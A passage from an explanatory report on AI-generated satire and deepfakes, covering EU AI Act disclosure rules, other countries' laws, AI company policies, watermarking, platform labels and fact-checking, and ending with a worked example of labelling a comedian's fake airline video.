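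Whether something is a parody still matters under that test. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that when the ridicule in a parody comes through, customers are unlikely to think the company is mocking itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that people surveyed may say a company approved a parody only because they assume every parody needs permission.

The fake Nike advert with Sydney Sweeney was a joke in a social media post, with no product for sale under Nike's name, so the older protection would probably still apply in courts that recognise it. The impostor Eli Lilly account is harder to classify because it used the company's name and logo as its own identity, which looks more like branding, but had nothing to sell. A satirist who prints a mock logo on T-shirts and sells them as a brand comes closest to VIP.

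A clear label reduces confusion about who made a parody, though a hidden one may not. The back of the Bad Spaniels toy's tag said that Jack Daniel's had nothing to do with it, but a trial court still found confusion before the case reached the Supreme Court. After the case returned to the trial court, that court ruled in January 2025 that confusion was unlikely, but that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation by associating it with dog excrement. A label doesn't prevent a tarnishment claim, because the claim doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Federal law exempts noncommercial uses from such claims, which should protect most jokes that people post online.

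### Voice and likeness

In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of stand-up in an imitation of the voice of Carlin, who had died in 2008. The podcast presented it as the work of an AI that had studied his material. The voice began by saying it was an impersonation, so attentive listeners had no reason to mistake it for Carlin.

Carlin's estate sued later that month, alleging that the makers had infringed his copyrights and his right of publicity. This right, which varies from state to state, gives people control over the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. In California it lasts for 70 years after death. A spokeswoman for one of the podcast's two hosts then said that the other host, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole script himself. The parties settled in April, and the makers agreed to take the special down permanently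 and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the special was lawful. It still shows why a label is a weak defence to this kind of claim. The notice at the start addressed the risk that listeners would think Carlin had recorded the jokes, but the estate objected to any use of his voice. The revelation that a human wrote the script weakened the copyright claim, which rested partly on the supposed AI's use of Carlin's recordings. It did less to weaken the likeness claim, because the audience heard Carlin's voice whoever wrote the words.

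A satirist's main defence is freedom of speech. When somebody claims that a work exploits a celebrity's likeness, California courts ask whether it adds enough creative expression to be more than an imitation. The Carlin special imitated his manner to talk about mass shootings, billionaires and AI. It was satire, but mostly of other people, so its makers would have had trouble explaining why they needed his voice in particular. Kohls could easily explain why he used Harris's voice, because she was the target of his video.

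## Disclosure rules in the European Union and other jurisdictions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required professional users of AI to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Satirical deepfakes also need a disclosure, but it can be less obtrusive. American courts have mostly considered whether a state may force satirists to label their work at all.

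Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the maker of a deepfake that belongs to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work" only has to disclose it in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give an official interpretation of these phrases. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

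The label a joke needs depends on whether its maker used AI professionally, whether the result is a deepfake and whether it is evidently satirical.

### Professional use

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. Somebody who makes a fake speech by a minister for fun and posts it on social media has no duty under the AI Act to label it, however many people see it. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a business, trade or freelance job. The creator of the Basin Creek retirement village, who sold T-shirts, would probably be a deployer under this test, as would a comedian with a steady advertising income from AI sketches.

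The personal exception leaves a good deal of AI comedy outside the disclosure rules. *Drowning in AI Slop* points out that it could apply to a large share of social media users. Only individuals can rely on it, so a political party such as the Partido Popular cannot.

The rule also applies to deployers outside the EU who expect people in the EU to see their content, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet that condition. An American YouTuber who makes a living from parody could therefore have to label a video in Europe even though an American court would not let a state require the label. A European authority would probably struggle to collect a fine from a small channel abroad.

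When a company orders an advert and leaves the decisions about AI to an agency, the agency is the deployer, not the company. A platform that only hosts a user's video is not a deployer.

### The four parts of the deepfake definition

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI. It must closely resemble an existing person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event, though it need not be identical. It must also falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

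The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic picture of an invented politician qualifies. Build-A-Bear's satanic bears would presumably qualify too, because a shop could stock them. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese do not qualify.

A satirist can therefore avoid the rule by showing something impossible that has no potential to mislead. But a story about an impossible event can include a picture of something possible, as the story about the jet in the Ozark cave did.

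Authenticity concerns where content came from, for instance whether a real person stood in front of a camera, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. To decide whether content falsely appears authentic or truthful, the deployer has to consider its realism, message and setting, and what the audience expects. Cinema audiences don't expect special effects to be real, so an AI-generated background is unlikely to make a film a deepfake. The maker's intentions don't matter, so the authorities don't have to decide whether the maker was joking.

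The reasonable-reader test that The Onion defended in its American brief relies on an average reader, whereas the Commission's test requires deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. Content may meet the Commission's test if it would look authentic to these groups. A deadpan video on a public platform will often do so, since somebody is likely to believe it.

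### When satire is evident

The Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, including irony, sarcasm, mockery and pastiche. A prank like the picture of the escaped South Korean wolf would not qualify, because it criticised nobody. The fan's Pepsi advert also had no evident target, but it might count as a creative work, and those get the same lighter disclosure rules as satire.

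The satire must also be evident to the people who see it. The European Commission gives three factors for judging this:

- whether the content has a style typical of satire, such as irony or exaggeration
- whether it appears somewhere that people associate with satire
- what the audience expects

If the audience might find the nature of the content unclear, the ordinary label applies.

The lighter regime is narrower than it looks because the satire must be evident. It covers only content that people recognise as satire but whose footage they may believe is genuine, such as a sketch that clearly mocks a minister but seems to use the minister's real words. Content needs the ordinary label if people might not recognise it as a joke. It needs no label if nobody in the foreseeable audience could take it for real, because it is then not a deepfake.

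Before the guidelines appeared, Barata Mir (2025) argued for a broader approach in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by a technology industry association. The paper objects that the law treats as "evident" something that often is not. Because political speech is strongly protected, Barata Mir wants the artistic and satirical categories to cover any creative work, including adverts, and labels generally to be kept off the content itself.

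The Commission instead chose a strict interpretation, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood also notes. The Commission recognises that labels can affect freedom of expression, but argues that the risk of deception still needs an adequate response. Barata Mir's argument is more persuasive for a political cartoonist than for an advertiser, who has a commercial reason to make a fake demonstration look real. The strict interpretation also burdens satirists fairly little if the ordinary label is small. It mainly harms deadpan comedians, whose work is deliberately ambiguous.

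A deepfake that is both informative and creative always counts as informative and needs the ordinary label. This rule presumably does not cover a mock news report in which everything is invented, because such a report only imitates information. A comedy programme that explains a real scandal and illustrates it with a deepfake of the minister involved is harder to classify. Read literally, the rule would require the ordinary label even if all the programme's viewers know they are watching comedy.

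### A politician at a bus stop and a chief executive's message

Suppose a satirical magazine publishes a realistic AI image of a transport minister, who has just cut rural bus services, waiting in the rain at an overgrown bus stop. The magazine is a business, so the use is professional. The image closely resembles a real man in a scene that could happen, and some readers might take it for a photograph, so it is a deepfake. It also criticises a policy through irony, in a magazine whose readers expect jokes, so the lighter label is enough. The European Commission gives a similar example of satire, an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions.

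The picture would probably need no label if it showed the minister on a dragon. If the publisher moved the original picture to a page that looks like a local newspaper, it would need the ordinary label, because readers could no longer recognize the irony from the setting or from what they expected to see there.

The Commission's examples of deepfakes also include a video in which a realistic double of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results, with no intent to deceive or mock anyone. In a satirical version, the double might thank employees for agreeing to work without pay. The target would fit the definition of satire, which covers criticism of business, and the announcement is exaggerated. If the video appears in a comedy show, the satire is probably evident.

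The same video would be ambiguous if a comedian posted it alone from an account that resembled the company's, because it imitates an ordinary corporate message. An employee who saw only the first ten seconds would have no reason to suspect a joke. If the double instead announced that a real factory was closing, the video would also lack the exaggeration that hints at satire. The comedian would then need to use the ordinary label, though it might still do little to reassure the factory's workers.

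The maker of a labelled deepfake can still break the law by violating the rights of the person shown, including rights under data protection law and any national law that protects a person's image or voice.

### The Code of Practice and the EU icon

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives the practical details of labelling. Deployers can choose whether to sign it. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. Deployers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the authorities may ask them for more information.

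The code comes with a free icon, which is also optional. All three versions show the letters "AI". One adds "GENERATED" for content made entirely by AI, and another adds "MODIFIED" for content AI has partly changed. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with words better than the one with only the letters. Deployers can use their own label if it meets the same requirements.

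The code treats satirical deepfakes differently mainly in where the label goes.

| | Ordinary deepfake | Evidently satirical deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Design | "AI" icon or equivalent label | The same |
| Position on screen | On the content, or appearing to be on it | May be next to the image or video frame |
| Timing in a video | At the start and, where possible, at regular intervals | By the time people first see the deepfake, and for long enough to notice |
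| Cinemas and exhibitions | No special option | May be on a ticket, in a leaflet or at the entrance |

The code requires a label that people notice without doing anything extra, so a notice in a YouTube description that viewers have to open, like Christopher Kohls's, would not comply. The code is less clear about end credits. It includes them as a possible place for the notice but also requires disclosure by the time people first see the deepfake.

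The German government's official website, Bundesregierung, gives satirical photomontages and feature films as examples of works whose notice need not interfere with the audience's experience. A small icon beside a picture would answer Kohls's complaint that California's notice would cover his whole video, but it would not satisfy an American satirist who objects to any compulsory label.

The code describes the label as a way to inform people about artificial origin, not about "the trustworthiness of the content". The sincere message from the chief executive's double and the joke about unpaid work could therefore carry the same icon. Article 50(4) does not require the word "satire", so a maker can comply without telling anyone the content is a joke.

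### Reposts

The European Commission expects deployers to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee from the channels they intend to use. They need not consider how third parties might spread a joke beyond that audience.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act can leave nobody with a duty to label the version of a sketch most likely to mislead people. For example, a comedian might show a realistic AI-generated sketch only to paying subscribers who all expect jokes. If none of them would take it as authentic, it is not a deepfake and needs no label. A subscriber then posts a clip on X, where strangers believe it. The comedian has broken no rule, the subscriber is not a deployer because they did not use AI, and X only hosts the clip.

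The limit is fair to the comedian, who can't control what subscribers do. It matters less for a joke on a public social media account, because the maker can foresee a large and varied audience.

The lighter label is also easier to lose, even when the maker follows the code. An ordinary deepfake usually carries its icon in the picture, and the code calls for repeated display partly because people take screenshots and cut clips. A satirical deepfake may have its icon beside the frame, where a screenshot can easily leave it out. This is a problem because losing its context is one of the main ways satire misleads people. A satirist can choose to put the icon in the picture, and the code encourages deployers to work with platforms to preserve labels.

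The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap. It requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, public debate and safety, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. That measure also covers fakes made without AI, so a platform could mark the doctored photograph in the fake Palantir advert however it was made.

The law does not require any particular measure. *Drowning in AI Slop* examined posts collected from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, mostly by searching for subjects such as wars, floods and Donald Trump. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes found in these risky contexts. The figure comes from a sample of 500 posts checked by hand, so it is a rough estimate.

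### AI-written satire

*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) explains that text is never a deepfake under the AI Act. A mock news article therefore falls under a different part of Article 50(4), which requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

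The part on text does not mention satire, and it is uncertain whether a joke counts as text meant to inform the public. The European Commission considers text informative if it is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts". The Commission excludes fantasy novels, and a satirist could argue that an invented story about a minister is equally fictional. But the story also expresses an opinion about politics, which makes it more like the text the rule covers.

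If the rule does apply, the exception for human review is poorly suited to jokes. The Commission considers fact-checking the minimum for a review, so correcting the spelling is not enough. But fact-checking a mock interview with a minister would only confirm that it was invented. A sensible alternative would be to check the real events behind the joke and make sure that readers can recognise the rest as invented, but the guidelines do not mention this.

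An established satirical newspaper may find it easier to qualify, because the code lets media companies that already follow editorial standards use their existing procedures. A lone satirist who earns money from a page of generated headlines would need a policy for reviewing them, would have to publish contact details for whoever is responsible, and would not qualify if the headlines were posted unread.

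Satirists could also argue from the law's wording that the lighter regime covers satirical articles, but the argument is weak. The clause on satire limits the obligations "set out in this paragraph", and the rule on text is in the same numbered paragraph. However, the clause is in the part about deepfakes and goes on to refer to "such generated or manipulated content". The Commission's summary also applies the lighter regime only to deepfakes.

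All this is interpretation, and legal commentators do not seem to have addressed AI-written satire directly. Barata Mir lists two exceptions to the rule on text, for law enforcement and for human review, and neither is for satire. A mock article that an editor has properly reviewed may therefore need no label, while a satirical deepfake video always needs one. This difference is odd, given how convincing AI-written text can be.

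### Fines and later dates

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. A politician who dislikes a sketch could therefore ask an official to decide whether it was evidently satirical, much as American satirists feared under state laws. But the authority would decide which label the sketch needed, not whether the satirist could publish it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, according to the European Commission. A satirical company with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €6,000, and a media group with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

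Article 50(2) separately requires generative AI providers to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, but this extension did not apply to visible labels. Deployers need not label deepfakes made before 2 August, but they must label older AI-written text covered by the rule on text if they first publish it after that date.

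### South Korea, China, India and Denmark

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. AI businesses must clearly disclose that realistic sound, images or video are artificial, but for artistic or creative works they can do so in a way that does not interfere with people's enjoyment. The law doesn't mention satire, which would have to qualify as creative expression for this more flexible rule to apply. The duty applies to businesses that offer AI products and services, so it would not have required the man who made the wolf picture to label it. South Korea's stricter election law prohibits realistic deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote and has no express exception for satire.

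*Drowning in AI Slop* lists China among the jurisdictions that require people to mark or disclose AI-generated content. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. They require both visible labels and marks hidden in files, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it. The measures have no exception or lighter label for satire.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require prominent labels on realistic AI-generated audio and visual content. Large platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are artificial. The rules exclude routine editing, some educational and professional materials, and changes that improve accessibility. They do not exclude satire, so a realistic parody of a politician needs the same label as any other realistic fake.

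Denmark already applies the AI Act but wants to go further than disclosure. A draft law would make it illegal to share realistic imitations of people without their permission, and people could report such imitations to platforms as illegal content. The draft exempted imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or social criticism, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), a European Commission service on intellectual property. The exemption would not protect misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

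Denmark's government had expected its deepfake law to take effect in July 2026, but introduced the bill only on 8 October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Culture minister Zenia Stampe hoped it would start at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). In *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, Olson (2026) presents the Danish approach as a way for individuals to get platforms to remove deepfakes.

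If the final law keeps the exception for satire, Danish courts will have to decide how to treat a joke that becomes harmful only when people misunderstand it. For example, a comedian might post a fake announcement by a chief executive as satire, which could become dangerous misinformation if someone else reposts it without the caption. A court could protect the comedian and still treat the repost as illegal, but the draft does not make clear whether the harm should also count against the original.

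## How generating tools, publishers and platforms can prevent a misreading

Courts and regulators usually deal with a joke after it has misled people. Those who generate, publish and host it can act earlier to stop people from mistaking it for fact.

A comedian plans a 40-second AI-generated video to mock the extra fees that budget airlines charge. In it, the chief executive of a real airline stands at a lectern next to the company's logo and announces that fares no longer include daylight. From Monday, passengers will pay £3 to raise the window blind. After 25 seconds the speech gets sillier. He says that a view of the Alps costs extra, and that the airline will fine anyone in a middle seat who leans over to look and will auction the sunset. Her caption reads "Satire, made with AI. He never said this."

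The fee is absurd, but some people would believe it. In 2009 Michael O'Leary of Ryanair said on British television that the airline was considering a coin slot on its toilet doors.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI allow

The rules of an AI tool may prevent a comedian from using it to make a realistic video of a real man. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit deceit and impersonation, and do not mention satire. The comedian could argue that her caption prevents confusion, but the policy covers uses that "could" confuse, and the video will look real to anyone who sees it without the caption. A cartoon of the same man would be safer. OpenAI was wary of fake posts long before it could generate video. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could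 not use its models to build generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the only one of the four companies' policies that protects satire by name. It bans impersonation that misleads audiences about where content came from, but adds that this "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The comedian could therefore have Anthropic's model Claude write the script if she clearly discloses that it is a joke. The policy's election rules don't repeat this exception. They ban content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including invented statements. Clearly disclosed parody is presumably still allowed, since it doesn't falsely appear to come from the candidate, but political satirists have to infer that from the rules.

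Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A comedian who discloses the imitation and doesn't mean to deceive doesn't break this rule. The policy allows exceptions on artistic grounds, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalistic uses. But another clause bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which would rule out much satire if Google enforced it literally.

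xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person" and portraying anyone "in a false light", and does not mention satire. The first rule would probably permit a labelled parody. The second is harder to reconcile with one, because an invented speech nearly always shows the speaker in a light that is, strictly speaking, false.

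The rules differ mainly in whether they depend on consent or disclosure. A consent rule protects well against fraud, but it lets the person being mocked block the satire, and few chief executives would agree to appear in a comedian's video. A disclosure rule suits satire better, though it relies on a notice that may not stay with the video.

In October 2025, after people used its video generator Sora to make disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but gave more weight to letting public figures and their families control how their likenesses are used. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* objects that politicians can put pressure on AI companies too. It imagines a world in which half of the image generators allow mockery only of Democrats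 and the other half block all depictions of real people.

A company's written rules also don't always match what its tool produces, because its filters may block a harmless request or miss a forbidden one.

### Marks that survive cropping and screen recording

The comedian's finished video may carry several marks of its origin. A visible watermark is part of the picture, so it survives screen recording, but cropping can remove it. Sora's watermark moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that many of these watermarks included the creator's name.

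Critics found Sora's watermark "incredibly easy" to hide, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*. OpenAI replied that dealing with deceptive videos required an "ecosystem-wide effort", and that it also used metadata and could trace videos internally. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the app was due to close on 26 April and developers' access on 24 September. Old Sora videos can still circulate, with or without their watermarks.

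Signed metadata is a record of how a file was made. Under C2PA, a technical standard that several platforms have adopted, the generating tool attaches this record and signs it cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own entries. But the record isn't part of the picture itself. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that a screenshot removes it, and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it out. A screen recording also creates a new file without the original signature. Because the record is so easily lost, its absence isn't evidence that a video is authentic or fake.

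An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture that software can detect but people can't see. Google designed its version, SynthID, to survive cropping, filters and compression, and OpenAI now uses it too. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID mark in a clip posted on X, so the mark had survived at least the upload. It may also survive a clean screen recording, which copies the picture fairly faithfully. However, tight cropping leaves less of the pattern to detect, and filming a screen with a phone distorts it.

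A platform's own AI label is usually easier to lose than any of these, because the platform displays it around the video rather than building it into the file. An AI-generated video of enormous waves at Gordon's Bay in South Africa had TikTok's label "Contains AI-generated media". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026) found the footage later on Threads, where a post presented it as real.

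When no mark survives, a fact-checker can try detection software. Lead Stories ran the video of Susan Dell dancing through two programs, which put the likelihood that it was AI-generated at 87.5% and up to 99%. These figures are estimates, and such programs can wrongly flag genuine footage as AI-generated.

None of these methods shows that the comedian was joking. The generator can record which model made the file, but it cannot reliably determine why she wanted it, and a swindler using the same model would get the same mark. C2PA lets publishers add their own statements, so a satirical magazine could sign one saying that a video is a joke. But that statement would be lost in a screenshot, like the rest of the record, and a propagandist could sign the same one.

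Websites can already label an article as satire with the "SatiricalArticle" type in Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software. A search engine could use this tag to avoid summarising a joke as fact, but the tag disappears if someone copies only the text to another site.

### Broadcasters, newsrooms and satirical outlets

Few published rules seem to deal specifically with AI-generated comedy, so editors mostly have to apply general ones. In its 2023 standards, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything from a generative tool as unvetted source material and not to transmit AI images that falsely depict reality. It made an exception for an AI image that is the subject of a story, if the caption labels it clearly. Under that rule, the agency could report on the comedian's video and show a labelled picture from it, but could not use the picture to illustrate a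 story about airline fees. The BBC's AI guidance requires active human editorial oversight of comedy as well as news.

Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, told broadcasters in 2023 that its existing code covers deepfakes. The code forbids factual programmes from materially misleading the audience. A sketch show has more freedom than a news bulletin, but if someone clips a sketch that imitates a bulletin, viewers may not be able to tell that it came from a comedy show.

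Channel 4's alternative Christmas message of 2020 starred a deepfake of Queen Elizabeth II. The fake Queen began in the style of the real broadcast, then performed a dance routine popular on TikTok. Viewers who saw the dance were unlikely to miss the joke, but a still from the opening would have looked much like the real broadcast.

Some satirical outlets tell their audiences what is invented. The Onion has long told readers that it uses invented names except when it is satirising public figures. This protects ordinary people who might share a character's name, but not people such as chief executives. The cartoon South Park opens with a notice that its characters are fictional, even those based on real people, and that it impersonates all celebrity voices "poorly". The notice is itself a joke, so it takes little away from the programme.

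A satirist can make a serious case for publishing deadpan comedy without a disclaimer. This preserves the surprise and lets readers who briefly believe that an airline charges a daylight fee realise how low their expectations of airlines have sunk. Disclaimers can also discourage people from judging what they read for themselves, which leaves them less prepared for lies that carry no disclaimer. Lead Stories accepts this case at least in part, since it counts a funny meme about a government policy as valid satire even without a disclaimer.

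The argument for labelling satire is that the satirist benefits from surprising the audience, while a misreading mostly harms other people. If the satire invents a statement by an airline's chief executive, passengers may cancel bookings or argue with cabin crew, and the executive has to deny saying it. A satirist who posts publicly also cannot know who will see the work.

The deadpan argument is strongest for a written article in an outlet known for satire, where readers can find clues in both the outlet's name and the text. It is much weaker for a realistic video of a real person saying something he might plausibly say.

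### What the platforms require

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that realistic AI-generated content on Facebook and Instagram has to carry a label. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), the company will limit the reach of unlabelled posts and notify their creators, who can then disclose their use of AI or ask for a review. Meta will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly leave out the label. Obviously unreal content, such as the popular AI cartoons about quarrelling fruit, is exempt. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) adds that an earlier rule covered only video and audio, while the new one also covers photorealistic stills. A screenshot of the airline video therefore now needs a label as well.

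Harrison Dupré doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much realistic AI content is already on its platforms.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing automated labels that explain how somebody used AI in a post and why the system flagged it. Creators can dispute a label, and X can use their feedback to train the system. Such a label could tell viewers that only the voice in a parody is artificial, while a label that just says "AI-generated" does not. Hutchinson expects false positives to annoy creators.

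The table compares these measures with longer-standing rules on parody and satire.

| Platform | Realistic AI content | Parody and fan accounts | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Needs a label or loses reach | May not impersonate others to deceive | Can excuse a post that would otherwise break the rules, if it mocks the offensive idea |
| YouTube | Creators must disclose it, often in the description | Fan channels must identify themselves in the name or handle | Counts in a video's favour when somebody asks YouTube to remove an AI imitation of them |
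| TikTok | Creators must label it | Must identify themselves in the account name | A label does not save some fakes, such as invented endorsements by public figures |
| X | Automated labels on trial | Must identify themselves at the start of the account name | Allowed unless it causes significant confusion about whether media is authentic |

X's rule on account names, introduced in April 2025, is more useful than a notice in the profile because the name appears beside every post. The rule helps less when a screenshot leaves out the name, and it doesn't help at all when another account uploads the video.

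The comedian can satisfy most of these rules by ticking a box that says she used AI. Viewers will then learn how she made the video, but not necessarily that the airline has no such fee. A satire label in the same menu would be a simple improvement, though swindlers could choose it too.

A creator who discloses her use of AI may also lose viewers. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) describes how companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube are moving to limit, label or demote content made entirely by AI. In August, Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Such a rule treats a labelled parody and an unlabelled hoax alike, because it depends on how the content was made, not on whether it misleads anyone.

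Platforms may also have to remove a fake for reasons unrelated to deception. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overruled the company and found that a deepfake of a British local politician should come down because it contained hate speech against refugees, which an AI label would not have remedied.

### How fact-checkers rate a joke

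Meta's *Content fact-checkers prioritize* (2025) says that the company's partners typically leave clearly satirical or humorous posts alone. Lead Stories also usually ignores ridiculous stories, but may check one if several commenters seem to believe it. In its policy, it reminds satirists that their audience may include children, drunk people and foreign journalists who have never heard of The Onion.

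The comedian's captioned video should earn a "Satire" rating from Lead Stories, because it is funny, mocks a business practice and gives a reasonable person enough clues. If a page with a name such as Airline News posted the first ten seconds as a real announcement, Lead Stories would rate that copy "False". The same footage can therefore get different ratings depending on how someone presents it. The decision would be harder if the comedian posted the whole video without a caption. A joke that mocks someone does not need a disclaimer, so the fact-checker would have to judge whether a reasonable person would recognise the joke in the first 25 seconds or keep watching until the auction of the sunset.

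These ratings have different effects. In countries where Meta still uses outside fact-checkers, it "dramatically" reduces the distribution of posts rated "False" or "Altered", according to its page *How fact-checking works*. It reduces the distribution of "Partly False" posts less. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says the company generally labels posts rated "Missing Context" without limiting their distribution. An older version of the first page, *How fact checking works* (January 2025), says that a "Satire" rating brings no label or restriction, although Facebook attaches the fact-check article to the post. The newer version says that Meta also stops recommending a post after a fact-checker has rated it. Read literally, that includes satire, so even this favourable rating might reduce the comedian's audience.

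An AI label can help her. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines "Altered" content as media that people have edited or synthesised in ways that could mislead, but excludes media that has one of Meta's AI labels. A labelled post could still be rated "False" if it presented the daylight fee as real news.

Meta uses software to find identical or nearly identical copies of a post that a fact-checker has rated, and can reduce their distribution too. This helps when dozens of accounts repost one deceptive clip. But it could harm a satirist if the software treats the captioned original as a copy of the deceptive version, since the two may share every frame and differ only in the words around them.

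Fact-checkers disagree on how to rate a joke that has lost its context. MediaReview, a vocabulary for describing misleading media in a form software can read, has a category for satire and parody. It suggests that a repost without the relevant context is more likely to count as "missing context" than as satire. Lead Stories' "False" rating is clearer for readers, who mainly want to know whether the fee exists, but "missing context" may be fairer to someone who shared the joke innocently.

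The wording of a correction also matters. Lead Stories puts a short verdict on the picture at the top of each article. It used "Made With AI" for the dancing video of Susan Dell and "A Parody" for the staged interview between two AI agents. Someone who sees only the first verdict learns that the dance never happened, but not that the video started as a joke.

### Testing and repairing the airline video

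Before posting, the comedian can check whether people misread the video when they see it out of context. Ideally, she should show each version to a few people who don't know about the project and ask them what the airline has announced. She can't judge this herself because she already knows the joke.

Even without its caption, the full video includes the Alps, the fines and the auction, so most people who watch to the end should recognize it as satire. But those who leave after 15 seconds have heard only a plausible announcement.

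The still is easier to misread. If it shows the chief executive, the logo and the subtitle "Passengers will pay £3 to raise the window blind", it looks like a screenshot from a news report, and the only exaggeration in it is the fee.

Whether a five-second clip includes the silliest material depends on where somebody cuts it. If clips can start on any whole second, a 40-second video contains 36 of them. The silliest material begins at 25 seconds, so the 21 clips (58%) that start between 0 and 20 seconds include none of it. The real risk of a misleading clip is probably higher, because a person who wants to provoke outrage will choose the most believable sentence.

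The most thorough fix is to make the premise plainly impossible. The chief executive could announce that the airline has bought the sun, while passengers behind him sit in deckchairs on the wing of a flying plane, visible in every still and clip. Viewers can accept a realistic likeness as comedy when the scene is outlandish enough. The Danish article *AI-videoer med skandaleramt direktør og kinesiske spioner får millioner til at grine* (Tjekdet, 2026) describes a highly realistic deepfake in which a Chinese spy seduces Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a bar. The article reports that this and similar videos made people smile and did not cause fears of misinformation. But with an impossible premise, the airline joke would lose much of its point, because the original mocked airlines' real practice of charging for what used to be free.

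The comedian could instead invent an airline, Pennywing, and its chief executive. People might still believe the fee, but they would not blame a real company, and most concerns about the real executive's likeness and the airline's trademark would disappear. The comedian would be criticising the whole industry, though, and the audience would lose the pleasure of recognising one boss. Changing a single letter of the real airline's name would be the worst compromise, because hardly anyone would notice, as with the fake Eli Lilly account.

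A notice inside the frame lets the comedian keep both her target and her premise. It needs to stay on screen throughout and sit where people are unlikely to crop it. A vertical phone video is often 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, so cropping it to a central square removes the top and bottom 420 pixels, along with any notice there. She could put "AI satire: not the real chief executive" just below the speaker's face, where television news prints a name and job title. This spoils some of the surprise, but she could add a joke to the notice, such as "who charges more", as long as the serious words remain easy to read.

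Timing can help a little. If the airline is about to announce its results or a real change in fees, viewers will expect news from the chief executive. The joke about Jeff Bezos and water appeared the day after he had spoken at a conference, which made a new quotation from him more believable. The comedian could wait a week and post in the morning, when she has the rest of the day to read the replies. Waiting would make the joke less topical, which is a serious loss for satire. Posting on April Fools' Day helps only temporarily, because people find the video later without noticing the date.

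Finally, she can write a correction before she needs it: "The airline has not announced a fee for window blinds. I made this video with AI as satire." She should put it in a pinned reply and on a public web page, where search engines and chatbots can find it. Otherwise the joke may be the only result they find for a question about daylight fees. She can also decide in advance to post the correction as soon as several people seem to believe the video, which is the sign Lead Stories looks for.

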